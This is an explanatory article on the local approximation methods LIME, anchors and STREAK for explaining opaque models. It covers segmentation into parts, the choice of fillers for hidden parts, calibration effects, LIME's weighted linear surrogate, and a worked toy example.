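# LIME, anchors and STREAK: the shared structure of local approximation explanations

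## What LIME, anchors and STREAK do, and the three features they share

LIME, anchors and STREAK are methods for explaining why a machine learning model produced a particular output for a given input, such as why a classifier labelled a photograph "beagle" or why a credit model predicted that a loan would default. They date from 2016 to 2018 and belong to explainable AI, a field which aims to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. All three work from outside the model. They divide the input into parts, such as words or regions of an image, run the model on versions with some parts hidden, and use the outputs to report which parts mattered.

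LIME is the best known of the three. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its variants (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

### Opaque models and single predictions

An opaque model, or black box, is one that people can use only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Each such use is a call. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model may be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks tend to be opaque because they are complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict re-arrest, is opaque because it is proprietary. The language models that companies sell through an API (an interface for sending text in and getting text back)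 are usually opaque for both reasons. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, note that API access rules out any method that needs the model's internal gradients. An explanation method can then only alter the input and observe the output.

Post-hoc explanation means explaining a model after it has been trained. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) formally defines two kinds. Model explanation builds a comprehensible predictor that mimics the opaque model everywhere, such as a decision tree trained on a neural network's answers. Outcome explanation gives reasons for the opaque model's answer on one record and does not need to account for the model's logic elsewhere. LIME, anchors and STREAK all do outcome explanation. An alternative to post-hoc explanation is to train a comprehensible model on the original data and use it instead of the opaque one.

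A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate an opaque one. Guidotti and colleagues score surrogates on accuracy, which is how well their predictions match the true labels, and fidelity, which is how well those predictions match the opaque model's outputs. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would reproduce even the opaque model's mistakes, which is desirable because its purpose is to imitate that model.

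The usual reason for explaining one prediction at a time is that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply close to a given input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) adds that a simple imitation of a whole complex model cannot capture all of its behaviour, and that users cannot tell where the imitation goes wrong.

Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation altogether for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even an explanation with high fidelity can misidentify the features the model uses. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US criminal justice data, so a surrogate that predicts re-arrest from race can match a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks the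 news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

In that example, ProPublica had only recorded scores and could not query the model at will. Guidotti and colleagues raise the question of which kind of access one has to an opaque model, but set it aside. Someone who can query the model can change one field of a record, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes. If the model ignores that field, it won't. LIME, anchors and STREAK all need this access, and it largely protects them from the mistake Rudin describes in the COMPAS case. Her broader point that an approximation fails somewhere still applies to them.

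Her alternative, using an interpretable model from the start, is most convincing for data in tables. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The case is weaker for text and images, where Ribeiro and colleagues observe that hardly any interpretable rule-based systems are suitable because there are so many possible features. And a customer who rents a closed language model cannot redesign it.

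### From gradients to parts

Explaining a model near one input is an older idea than LIME. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide to methods for explaining neural networks, suggest that it may have originated with Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Suppose a classifier gives each input x a probability p(x) of belonging to the positive class. Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of its prediction at a point x₀ as the gradient of p at that point:

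η(x₀) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x₀

This is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. A positive slope means raising that number a little would raise the probability, and the size of the slope measures how strongly the probability responds.

Some classifiers return a bare label and no probability. For these, Baehrens and colleagues build a surrogate out of the classifier's own labels. If g is the classifier and x₁, …, xₙ are data points, the estimated probability of class c at x is

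p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over the points with g(xᵢ) = c, divided by Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all points

where k is a bell-shaped weight that shrinks with distance. In words, it is the share of nearby points that the classifier puts in class c. The surrogate spans the whole data set, and the explanation is its slope at one place.

They tried this on 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, where the classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The explanations distinguished *Iris setosa* from versicolor by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones. A single ranking of the four measurements for the whole data set would not have shown this difference in direction.

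Four slopes are easy to read, but a photograph would yield at least one for every pixel. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) doubt that anyone can make sense of a gradient or a linear model when hundreds or thousands of features contribute. They instead explain in terms of parts, which are units of the input that the explainer keeps or hides as a whole: a word in a text, a column of a table, or a superpixel, an image region made by grouping adjacent pixels of similar colour or texture. A mask is a list with a 1 for each part to keep and a 0 for each part to hide.

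### The three methods

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it treats any model as opaque. LIME fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on many masked copies of the input, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and returns weights for a limited number of the input's parts. A positive weight counts towards a class and a negative one against it. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" in favour and "no fatigue" against. A more telling example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a problem that the accuracy figure had not, because it picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in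 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Anchors are the same three authors' response to a weakness in LIME. In one of their examples, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a favourable review, and a reader who expected the same in another sentence would misjudge the model. An anchor is an if-then rule. For example, if the words "not" and "bad" are both present, the model will predict "positive" with a probability of at least 0.95, whatever the other words are. For tables, the conditions concern columns. One rule for a loan model is that it predicts a bad loan if the FICO credit score is 649 or lower. The method searches for a short rule that holds often enough, and to test a rule it checks only whether the predicted label stays the same as for the original input. An early version, called aLIME, appeared in the same authors' 2016 paper *Nothing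 Else Matters*.

STREAK comes from the study of optimisation. Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues (2017), in *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, designed a general algorithm that picks a small, high-scoring set from a stream of items while seeing each item only once. Explaining image classifiers is one of its two applications in the paper; choosing variables for a regression is the other. They split an image into at most 30 superpixels and write f(S) for the probability that the opaque model gives to a label when the image shows only the superpixels in the set S. STREAK then looks for an approximate solution to

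maximise f(S) over all sets S with at most k parts

with k = 5 in their experiments, which used a network retrained to recognise five kinds of flower. The result is the set itself, a few patches of the photograph, with no weights and no rule attached.

| Method | Kind of part | Use of the opaque model's answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (2016) | Words, superpixels, table columns | Fits a surrogate to the probability of one class | A signed weight for each of a few parts |
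| Anchors (2018) | Words, superpixels, conditions on table columns | Checks whether the predicted label stays the same | An if-then rule |
| STREAK (2017) | Superpixels | Seeks the highest probability of one label | A small set of parts |

These outputs support different inferences. LIME's weights allow comparison between parts of the input but do not show whether any part is enough for the prediction. An anchor's conditions are enough for the prediction, up to a stated probability, but they are not ranked. STREAK's set shows which few regions, on their own, lead the model to give a high probability, but not what would happen if the rest of the picture changed.

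### Three shared features

Ras and colleagues present anchors and STREAK as improvements on LIME. Anchors address the uncertainty about where a linear explanation applies, and STREAK reduces the computation LIME needs for its many calls to the model. They write that all three methods segment the input into semantically meaningful parts for selection, must call the original opaque model, and explore explanations and model behavior locally.

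Ras and colleagues list the three features in one sentence and do not argue for them. They apply the list to all the local approximation methods they have discussed so far. Read literally, their claim covers the gradients of Baehrens and colleagues, which are local but involve no division into parts. The list does fit LIME, anchors and STREAK, though each feature raises a question.

Someone has to choose the parts before an explanation is produced, and the explanation can mention only those parts. Text is already divided into words. For images, a segmentation algorithm groups pixels by how they look, so the segments may not match meaningful parts such as a leg or an ear. The opaque model may use quite different units, such as the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model.

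Elenberg and colleagues note that a single call to a large network can take a few seconds, and a commercial language model charges for each one. To avoid repeated calls, Picov and Goru call the closed model once, keep its answer, and use a smaller open model to score how likely that answer is under each masked version of the prompt. On 50 test questions, their method matched human labels of the influential words better than gSMILE, a relative of LIME that calls the closed model for every altered prompt (an average F1 score of 0.51 against 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match). But the labels record which words people think should matter, so matching them is no evidence that the closed model used those words. The weights describe how the small model responds to the altered prompts, and explaining the closed model would still require calling it on them.

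Ribeiro and colleagues point out in the LIME paper that a feature that matters for the model as a whole may not matter near one input, and vice versa. An explanation is therefore safe to use only within some region around its input. An anchor's conditions define such a region. LIME's weights don't show where that region ends, and STREAK's set refers to a single image.

The explanations depend on choices that users rarely see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that assign a weight to each feature, concludes that all such methods rely on assumptions and that researchers should report these assumptions with the weights. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

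### A toy model

This invented example is small enough to work through each method by hand. A photograph has three parts: a head (H), a body (B) and grass (G). The opaque model returns the probability that the photograph shows a dog and predicts "dog" when that probability is above 0.5. The mask lists the parts in the order H, B, G.

| Visible parts | Mask | Probability of "dog" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
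| None | 000 | 0.05 | not dog |
| H | 100 | 0.70 | dog |
| B | 010 | 0.20 | not dog |
| G | 001 | 0.10 | not dog |
| H, B | 110 | 0.90 | dog |
| H, G | 101 | 0.60 | dog |
| B, G | 011 | 0.80 | dog |
| H, B, G | 111 | 0.95 | dog |

The prediction to explain is in the last row, "dog" at 0.95 for the whole photograph. The model is hard to summarise for two reasons. First, body and grass score only 0.20 and 0.10 alone but 0.80 together. Second, adding grass to the body raises the probability by 0.60, but adding it to the head lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.60. Real classifiers can also behave this way, and Elenberg and colleagues warn that revealing more of an image does not always raise the score.

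Eight calls are enough to fill in this table. A photograph with 30 superpixels has 2³⁰ masks, more than a billion, so in practice an explainer evaluates only a tiny fraction of them.

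## Dividing an input into parts and hiding some of them

The toy photograph was already divided into three parts. For a real input, an explainer must choose the parts and what replaces the hidden ones before it first calls the opaque model. Both choices can change the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues call the list of parts an interpretable representation. The original input x may consist of millions of numbers, such as three colour values for every pixel. Its interpretable version x′ is a short list with a 1 for each part, and changing some of the 1s to 0s gives a mask. The explanation refers only to the mask, but the model accepts only full inputs, so an explainer needs a rule for turning a mask into a full input.

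### Superpixels

LIME's software and the anchors experiments divide images with an algorithm called quickshift, while STREAK's experiments use SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). Both algorithms treat each pixel as a point in five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position, so pixels of similar colour in the same area lie close together.

Quickshift finds the places in this space where points are densest. It links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser spot, forming chains that end at density peaks. Pixels whose chains end at the same peak form a superpixel. The user can limit the length of each link but cannot directly set the number of superpixels.

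SLIC starts from a number of superpixels k that the user asks for. In an image of N pixels it places k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), then assigns each pixel to the closest centre in its neighbourhood. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance as

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance within the image, and m sets how much position counts against colour. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the centres settle. A large m produces compact patches of similar size, while a small m lets the patches follow colour boundaries. For an image of 300 by 200 pixels and 30 superpixels, the centres start about 45 pixels apart.

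### Words and table columns

LIME needs no such algorithm for text. It lists the distinct words and gives each one a place in the mask. A word that occurs twice still has only one place, so in "The plot is not good and the acting is not good" a single zero removes both copies of "not". This bag-of-words representation ignores word order. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) suggests adding short word groups such as "not good" as parts, since a group can carry a meaning that its words lack separately. Some explainers for language models use whole sentences as parts.

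For tables, LIME cuts each numeric column into ranges, or bins, because a number cannot be present or absent in the way a word can. By default it makes four bins, with boundaries at the quartiles of the training data, so each bin holds a quarter of the rows. A column counts as present in an altered row if its value falls in the same bin as the value in the row being explained, and as absent otherwise. Suppose the boundaries for income are 20,000, 35,000 and 60,000, and the applicant earns 40,000. An altered row with an income of 58,000 gets a 1 for income, and one with 61,000 gets a 0.

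Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that LIME's explanation depends on the explained row only through the bins its values fall into. Two applicants who share a bin on every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model accepts one and rejects the other. An applicant whose income rises from 59,900 to 60,100 can get a completely different explanation if the change crosses a bin boundary. Anchors also use ranges as conditions, as in the rule about FICO scores.

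### From a mask back to an input

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write the rule as a formula. Let x be the original image and r a replacement image of the same size. If pixel u belongs to superpixel j, and z_j is the mask's entry for that superpixel, the new image has at u the value

z_j · x_u + (1 − z_j) · r_u

A pixel in superpixel j keeps its original value when z_j = 1 and takes its value from the replacement image r when z_j = 0. A mask of all ones returns the original image. Suppose a superpixel has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If r is black, hiding the superpixel changes all three values to 0. If r holds the average of each superpixel, all three become 0.4.

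Once r is fixed, each mask gives exactly one image. The same holds for text, where a zero deletes the word and the remaining words keep their order. In a table, a mask can match many different rows, because a 0 for income means only that the income lies in one of the three other bins. LIME picks one of those bins at random, then draws a value inside it from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that bin. *bLIMEy* (2019), a study of how to build explainers like LIME, calls this step "reverse sampling" and points out that tables do not require it. An explainer can draw complete rows first and then work out their masks. This would not work for images, because randomly drawn pixels do not form a picture.

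### What superpixels leave out

Words are mostly the semantically meaningful parts that Ras and colleagues describe, but superpixels may not be, because quickshift and SLIC receive no information about objects. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) reports that a single superpixel sometimes contains several objects, especially where objects overlap and in medical images. Noise and strong patterns such as zebra stripes also disrupt the division into superpixels. The paper's tool lets a user outline the objects by hand before an algorithm subdivides them.

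Splitting an object has a cost that Garreau and Mardaoui calculate exactly for a very simple model. It returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape extends over p superpixels, hiding any of them switches the model to 0, and LIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2. If all altered images count equally, LIME's weight for a superpixel is twice the difference between the model's average output when that superpixel is visible and its average output overall. The whole shape is visible with probability 1/2^p, or 1/2^(p−1) once one of its superpixels is known to be visible. The weight is therefore

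2 · (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1)

A shape that the model depends on completely gets a weight of 1 if it lies inside one superpixel, but only 1/8 on each superpixel if it is spread over four. A reader who looks only at the highest weights could miss the spread-out shape.

Hiding superpixels cannot reveal some kinds of model behaviour, however well the superpixels fit the objects. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and so responds to the tint of the whole picture. A mask can hide a tree or a house, but it cannot show the same scene in ordinary colours, which is the comparison that would expose the rule. If the filler is each superpixel's average colour, the image stays sepia even with everything hidden, and the model may still answer "retro" for every mask. LIME would then give every superpixel a weight near zero. With a grey filler,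 it would probably spread the weight over the whole picture without indicating that the tint was the reason.

Finding such a rule requires a different kind of change to the input. In LIMEcraft, a user can recolour, reshape or rotate a region and run the model again. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a skin-lesion classifier that gave one image a 54.79% probability of being a melanocytic naevus, an ordinary mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, the model gave a 99.80% probability of a benign keratosis-like lesion. A map of important superpixels could have shown that the prediction depended on the lesion, but not that it depended on the lesion's colour.

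### Comparing ways to divide an image

Schallner and colleagues made an early comparison of superpixel algorithms in 2019. They trained a neural network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, and it reached 96% accuracy on test data. They then selected 100 images of infected cells, each with one visible sign of the parasite. For the 85 that the network classified correctly, they compared the superpixel LIME ranked highest with an area people had marked by hand. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and is 1 for a perfect match.

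Quickshift scored 0.52 with LIME's default settings and 0.89 after tuning. Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which merges pixels across weak edges, scored 0.86. SLIC scored 0.96, and Compact-Watershed, which treats the image as a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points, scored 0.98. The researchers had tuned the algorithms to maximise this coefficient, so the scores show how well each can fit the task. They warn that the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Agreement with a hand-marked area is also weak evidence about what the network used.

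More recent work replaces these algorithms with segmentation foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections to outline whole objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which takes its regions from SAM (Segment Anything). SAM often returns overlapping regions, such as a car and its door. DSEG-LIME discards regions smaller than 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a tree with the door below the car, and uses the top level as parts. It assigns leftover areas to the nearest region. A user who wants more detail can then split the most important regions into their components and run LIME again.

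The researchers tested DSEG-LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with the network EfficientNetB4, setting the older algorithms to produce a similar number of regions, about 21 per image. With standard LIME, removing the regions in the explanation changed the prediction for 72 images with DSEG-LIME, 44 with Watershed, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. When they kept only those regions, the prediction stayed the same for 77 images with DSEG-LIME and 79 with Watershed. DSEG-LIME also did worse than SLIC and Watershed when the researchers removed regions one at a time in order of importance, though it did better than both when combined with three modified versions of LIME. Its explanations covered slightly more of the image than the others, and removing a larger area is by itself more likely to change the prediction.

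DSEG-LIME's clearest advantage was in human ratings. In a study using 20 of the images, 87 participants gave its explanations an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for Felzenszwalb's algorithm, 3.01 for SLIC and 1.99 for quickshift. But Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. They also expect the method to do worse where recognising the relevant parts takes specialist knowledge.

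Scanned documents are a harder test for superpixels, since their meaning lies in text and layout. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift and SLIC with text-block boxes from text-recognition software and with a plain four-by-four grid of rectangles. They hid regions by making them black.

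| Division of the page | Consistency | Local fidelity (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

Consistency is the rank correlation between explanations from repeated runs on the same page. R² is 1 when the surrogate exactly reproduces the network's outputs on the altered pages. Insertion starts with a fully hidden page and reveals its regions from most to least important, so a high score means that the network's confidence rises early. Deletion hides regions in the same order, and a low score is better.

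Text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, which Telnoff and colleagues attribute to regions that match the structure of the document. But the grid, whose rectangles ignore the content of the page, gave the most consistent explanations and a much higher R² than either superpixel algorithm. Much of the gain in consistency and R² therefore probably comes from having fewer parts, which also means that LIME needs fewer calls. When the researchers combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, consistency fell to 0.615. When they instead added everything outside the text boxes as one more region, the insertion score dropped from 0.764 to 0.179.

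Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code that reveals their category, and earlier research had found that networks often rely on it. Among 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Someone checking the network with SLIC would probably have missed its reliance on the code.

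Telnoff and colleagues think that SLIC diluted the small code's weight by merging the code with the background. Merging alone should not lower the weight unless the rest of the region pushes the prediction the other way, because hiding the merged region still hides the code. Splitting the code across several superpixels would lower its weight, as in Garreau and Mardaoui's calculation, and SLIC's less consistent rankings may also have contributed.

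### What fills a hidden part

A text classifier can process a sentence with words removed, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so any hidden area must be filled. The three methods differ in what they fill it with.

| Method | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Grey in the 2016 paper; each superpixel's average colour by default in the software | Nothing (the word disappears) | A value from a randomly chosen bin, drawn separately for each column |
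| Anchors | Another image | A similar word of the same part of speech | Values from a validation data set, drawn together as a row |
| STREAK | Only the chosen regions remain | Not applied | Not applied |

Elenberg and colleagues define STREAK's altered image as one that "contains only these regions" and do not specify a colour for the rest. That colour can greatly change the classifier's output. Sokol and Flach show this with a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they hid every segment but one, the probability was 77% if each hidden segment was filled with its average colour, but 9% if the hidden segments were black.

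Filling each segment with its average colour failed to hide the dog because neighbouring segments had slightly different averages. The borders between them preserved the outlines in the picture, so the classifier could still recognise the dog. Small segments make this worse because their pixels are often nearly uniform already. The same problem can affect a single part. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula implies that a superpixel's weight can be close to zero when the filler resembles the original, even if the model relies on that area. This can happen when a patch of clear sky is filled with its average colour.

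Black removes more information but also adds some. It is a neutral filler only if the model does not associate black with any class, and Sokol and Flach point out that this assumption usually goes unchecked in explainers. A black patch might count as evidence for a night scene, for example. The border between a visible segment and a black one also creates an edge that was not in the photograph.

A weight or a rule therefore describes the effect of replacing a part with a particular filler. In the toy model, hiding the grass lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.90. If the filler were a flat green that the model treats as grass, the probability would stay at 0.95 and the grass would seem irrelevant. Both results would describe the model correctly, because the first compares grass with no grass and the second compares textured grass with smooth grass.

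The same applies to text. Deleting "not" from "This movie is not bad" gives "This movie is bad", which reverses the meaning. Replacing it with a similar word might give "This movie is never bad", which keeps the meaning. A method that deletes words would therefore rate "not" as very important, while one that substitutes similar words could rate it as hardly important. Ribeiro and colleagues chose substitution for anchors so that the altered sentences would be coherent and the same length as the original. Later variants of LIME have also moved towards substitution. SS-LIME, which Knab and colleagues describe in their survey, replaces words with others of similar meaning.

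With a fixed filler, each mask has one output. With random fillers, as in anchors, the relevant quantity is an average over many replacements. If S is the set of visible parts, x_S their content and r a random filler for the rest, the two quantities are

f(x_S, r₀) for a fixed filler r₀, and E[f(x_S, r)] for a random filler r

where E stands for the average. For anchors, f is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. An average depends less on the peculiarities of one colour, but it depends on which replacements are likely. An anchor that holds 95% of the time over one collection of background images may hold less often over another.

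### Unrealistic inputs and realistic fillers

Most of these fillers produce inputs that would never occur in practice. LIME draws each column of a table separately, so it can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Anchors draw the unfixed columns together, which avoids such clashes among them, but the drawn values can still clash with the fixed ones. Ribeiro and colleagues call their altered images "quite unrealistic". For one explanation, they kept parts of a beagle and pasted other photographs over everything else. The network still classified the results as "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the dog was underwater, in the sky or had a human body.

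Those pictures showed that the network did not need legs or a plausible setting to recognise a beagle. Still, a model may behave differently on artificial inputs than on the ones it receives in use. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn against using these image explanations to compare one picture with another.

An obvious remedy is to make the filler realistic. *GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) does this with a generative adversarial network, a model that turns lists of random numbers into new images resembling its training data. To test a candidate anchor, the method starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the generated image closely matches the original in the anchor's segments. It then pastes the original segments over the generated image, so the result contains the exact anchor and a background that fits it.

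They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one image of each digit divided into 15 segments. Anchors shrank from an average of 4.2 segments with pasted images to 1.63 with the best version of the generator, and average precision rose from 0.982 to 0.993. But explanations took longer, going from 0.08 minutes each with pasted images to almost 35 minutes with the first version of the new method. Training a second network to find good starting points reduced this to 1.62 minutes. For a classifier that detected smiles in photographs of celebrities, the anchors they show consist of the mouth, the lower face or both.

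David and colleagues identify a reason to doubt that shorter anchors are an improvement. If an anchor contains a curve found only in the digit 2, the generator will nearly always complete the picture as a 2, and any competent classifier will then label it "2". The anchor passes the test even if the classifier does not use that curve and relies on another part of the digit, which the generator has filled in. The researchers concede that this weakens the explanation, since a segment may qualify merely because it is correlated with the pixels that matter.

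Rudin's COMPAS example raises the same difficulty. Changing one part at a time breaks the correlations in the data, and a realistic filler restores them. Unrealistic fillers separate the part a model uses from the parts that merely accompany it, but they create inputs of a kind the model was not trained on. Finding a shortcut, such as the code on a scanned page, requires breaking the correlations, while realistic fillers are more useful for learning when a prediction will hold for natural images.

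A model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated on artificial inputs, which is a further problem for explanation methods that use them. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured calibration on inputs with various shares of their features hidden, using an error measure that is 0 for perfect calibration. For a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, the largest average error at any level of hiding was 0.262 when zeros filled the hidden areas and 0.037 when blurring did. For another network, ResNet50, it was about 0.42 with either filler. On four tabular data sets, where the filler was each column's average, the largest errors ranged from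 0.012 to 0.863.

If confidence is unreliable on altered inputs, a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 may not mean that the hidden part carried that much evidence. Decker and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far poor calibration can distort an explanation. With d features, φ the explanation and φ* the one that a perfectly calibrated model would give, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

(1/d) · ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2 · CE_max + √(8 · log(1/δ))

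where the left side is the average squared difference between the two explanations and CE_max is the largest calibration error over all sets of hidden features. The limit is very loose. At 95% confidence the last term alone is about 4.9, whereas two scores between −1 and 1 can never have a squared difference above 4. The theorem therefore gives little idea of how wrong a particular explanation is, and the case for the claim rests on the experiments.

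Their remedy, ReCalX, adjusts the model's confidence according to how much of the input is hidden. It divides the scores from which the model computes its probabilities by a number T, and a larger T makes the probabilities less extreme. The researchers fit a separate T for each of ten levels of hiding, using 200 labelled examples. When the hidden parts were filled with zeros, this cut the largest calibration error of four image classifiers by 85% to 97%. LIME's explanations also changed less when the image was altered slightly. In another test, the researchers used Shapley values instead of LIME to rank the columns of a data set on electricity, then removed the top three and retrained the model. Its loss, a measure of error, rose by 33% with the recalibrated ranking and by 24% with the original one, which suggests that the top columns in the recalibrated ranking were more useful to the model.

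An explanation of an opaque model, however, is meant to capture the model's behavior, which is not quite the same as what helps predict the true label. A faithful surrogate should reproduce the model's mistakes, including overconfidence on half-hidden images, whereas ReCalX explains a corrected version of the model's probabilities. The correction divides all the scores by the same positive number, which does not change the top label, so it would not affect anchors. It can change the explanations from LIME and STREAK because they use the probabilities themselves.

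## How LIME fits a weighted linear model

LIME's linear surrogate is a formula that adds up a fixed weight for each visible part of the input. LIME reports these weights as its explanation.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The opaque model is f, and f(x) is the probability it gives to one class, so each class needs its own surrogate. G is a family of simple models, such as all linear models or all decision trees, and g is one of them. The function π_x(z) measures how close an altered input z is to x, and L measures how badly g approximates f in the neighbourhood that π_x defines. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. "Argmin" means the g that minimises the sum of L and Ω.

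In practice G is the family of linear models g(z′) = w · z′, where z′ is a mask and w · z′ is the sum of the weights of the visible parts. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered inputs:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and to infinity if it has more. LIME therefore looks for the best-fitting linear model that uses no more than K parts.

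### The algorithm

1. Draw N masks. For each one, LIME picks at random how many parts to keep, then which ones.
2. Rebuild a full input from each mask.
3. Call the opaque model on each rebuilt input and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each altered input the weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at distance 2σ.
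5. Choose K parts with Lasso.
6. Fit the weights of those K parts by least squares, which minimises L.

Step 5 uses lasso as a shortcut, because there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 superpixels out of 60, far too many to try. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. LIME starts with a penalty heavy enough to set every weight to zero, then lowers it until K parts have nonzero weights. The penalty also shrinks the weights of these parts, so LIME discards those values and fits the chosen parts again without the penalty.

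The released software differs from the 2016 paper at most of these steps. The table compares the two for images, based on the LIME package's documentation and Garreau and Mardaoui's account of its defaults.

| Step | 2016 paper | Software defaults for images |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing masks | Random number of visible parts | Each superpixel visible with probability 1/2 |
| Weighting | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/(2σ²)), with σ = 0.25 |
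| Choosing parts | Lasso, at most K parts | A limit of 100,000 parts, so in effect none |
| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge regression |
| Intercept | None in the formula | Included |

The change in how LIME draws masks affects which images the explanation describes. With 60 superpixels, about 99% of the software's masks hide between 20 and 40 of them, so the software almost never tries a nearly intact image. Under the published rule, about a third of the masks would hide fewer than 20. The software's weighting formula is the square root of the published one, so distant images keep more influence. With cosine distance and a width of 0.25, an image with half its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.50 in the software, instead of 0.25 under the published formula.

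Lasso is only an option in the software. If the user asks for six parts or fewer, the software adds parts one at a time. For more than six, it fits all the parts and keeps those with the largest weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights that pulls them towards zero. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that this penalty is negligible at the default of 1,000 altered images.

### LIME on the toy model

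Suppose LIME uses all eight masks of the dog photograph, counts them equally, includes an intercept and has no limit on the number of parts. The rule from the shape-detector example then gives the weights. The model's average output is 0.5375 overall and 0.7875 with the head visible, so the head's weight is twice the difference, 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the body and 0.15 for the grass. The surrogate is

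g = 0.0375 + 0.50 · H + 0.35 · B + 0.15 · G

where H, B and G are the entries of the mask.

| Visible parts | Opaque model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.5375 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.3875 | −0.1875 |
| G | 0.10 | 0.1875 | −0.0875 |
| H, B | 0.90 | 0.8875 | 0.0125 |
| H, G | 0.60 | 0.6875 | −0.0875 |
| B, G | 0.80 | 0.5375 | 0.2625 |
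| H, B, G | 0.95 | 1.0375 | −0.0875 |

The surrogate ranks the head first, which is reasonable, and its R² is 0.84. But it predicts a probability above 1 for the whole photograph, because a sum of weights isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. Its largest error is for body and grass together, where it predicts 0.5375 and the model gives 0.80.

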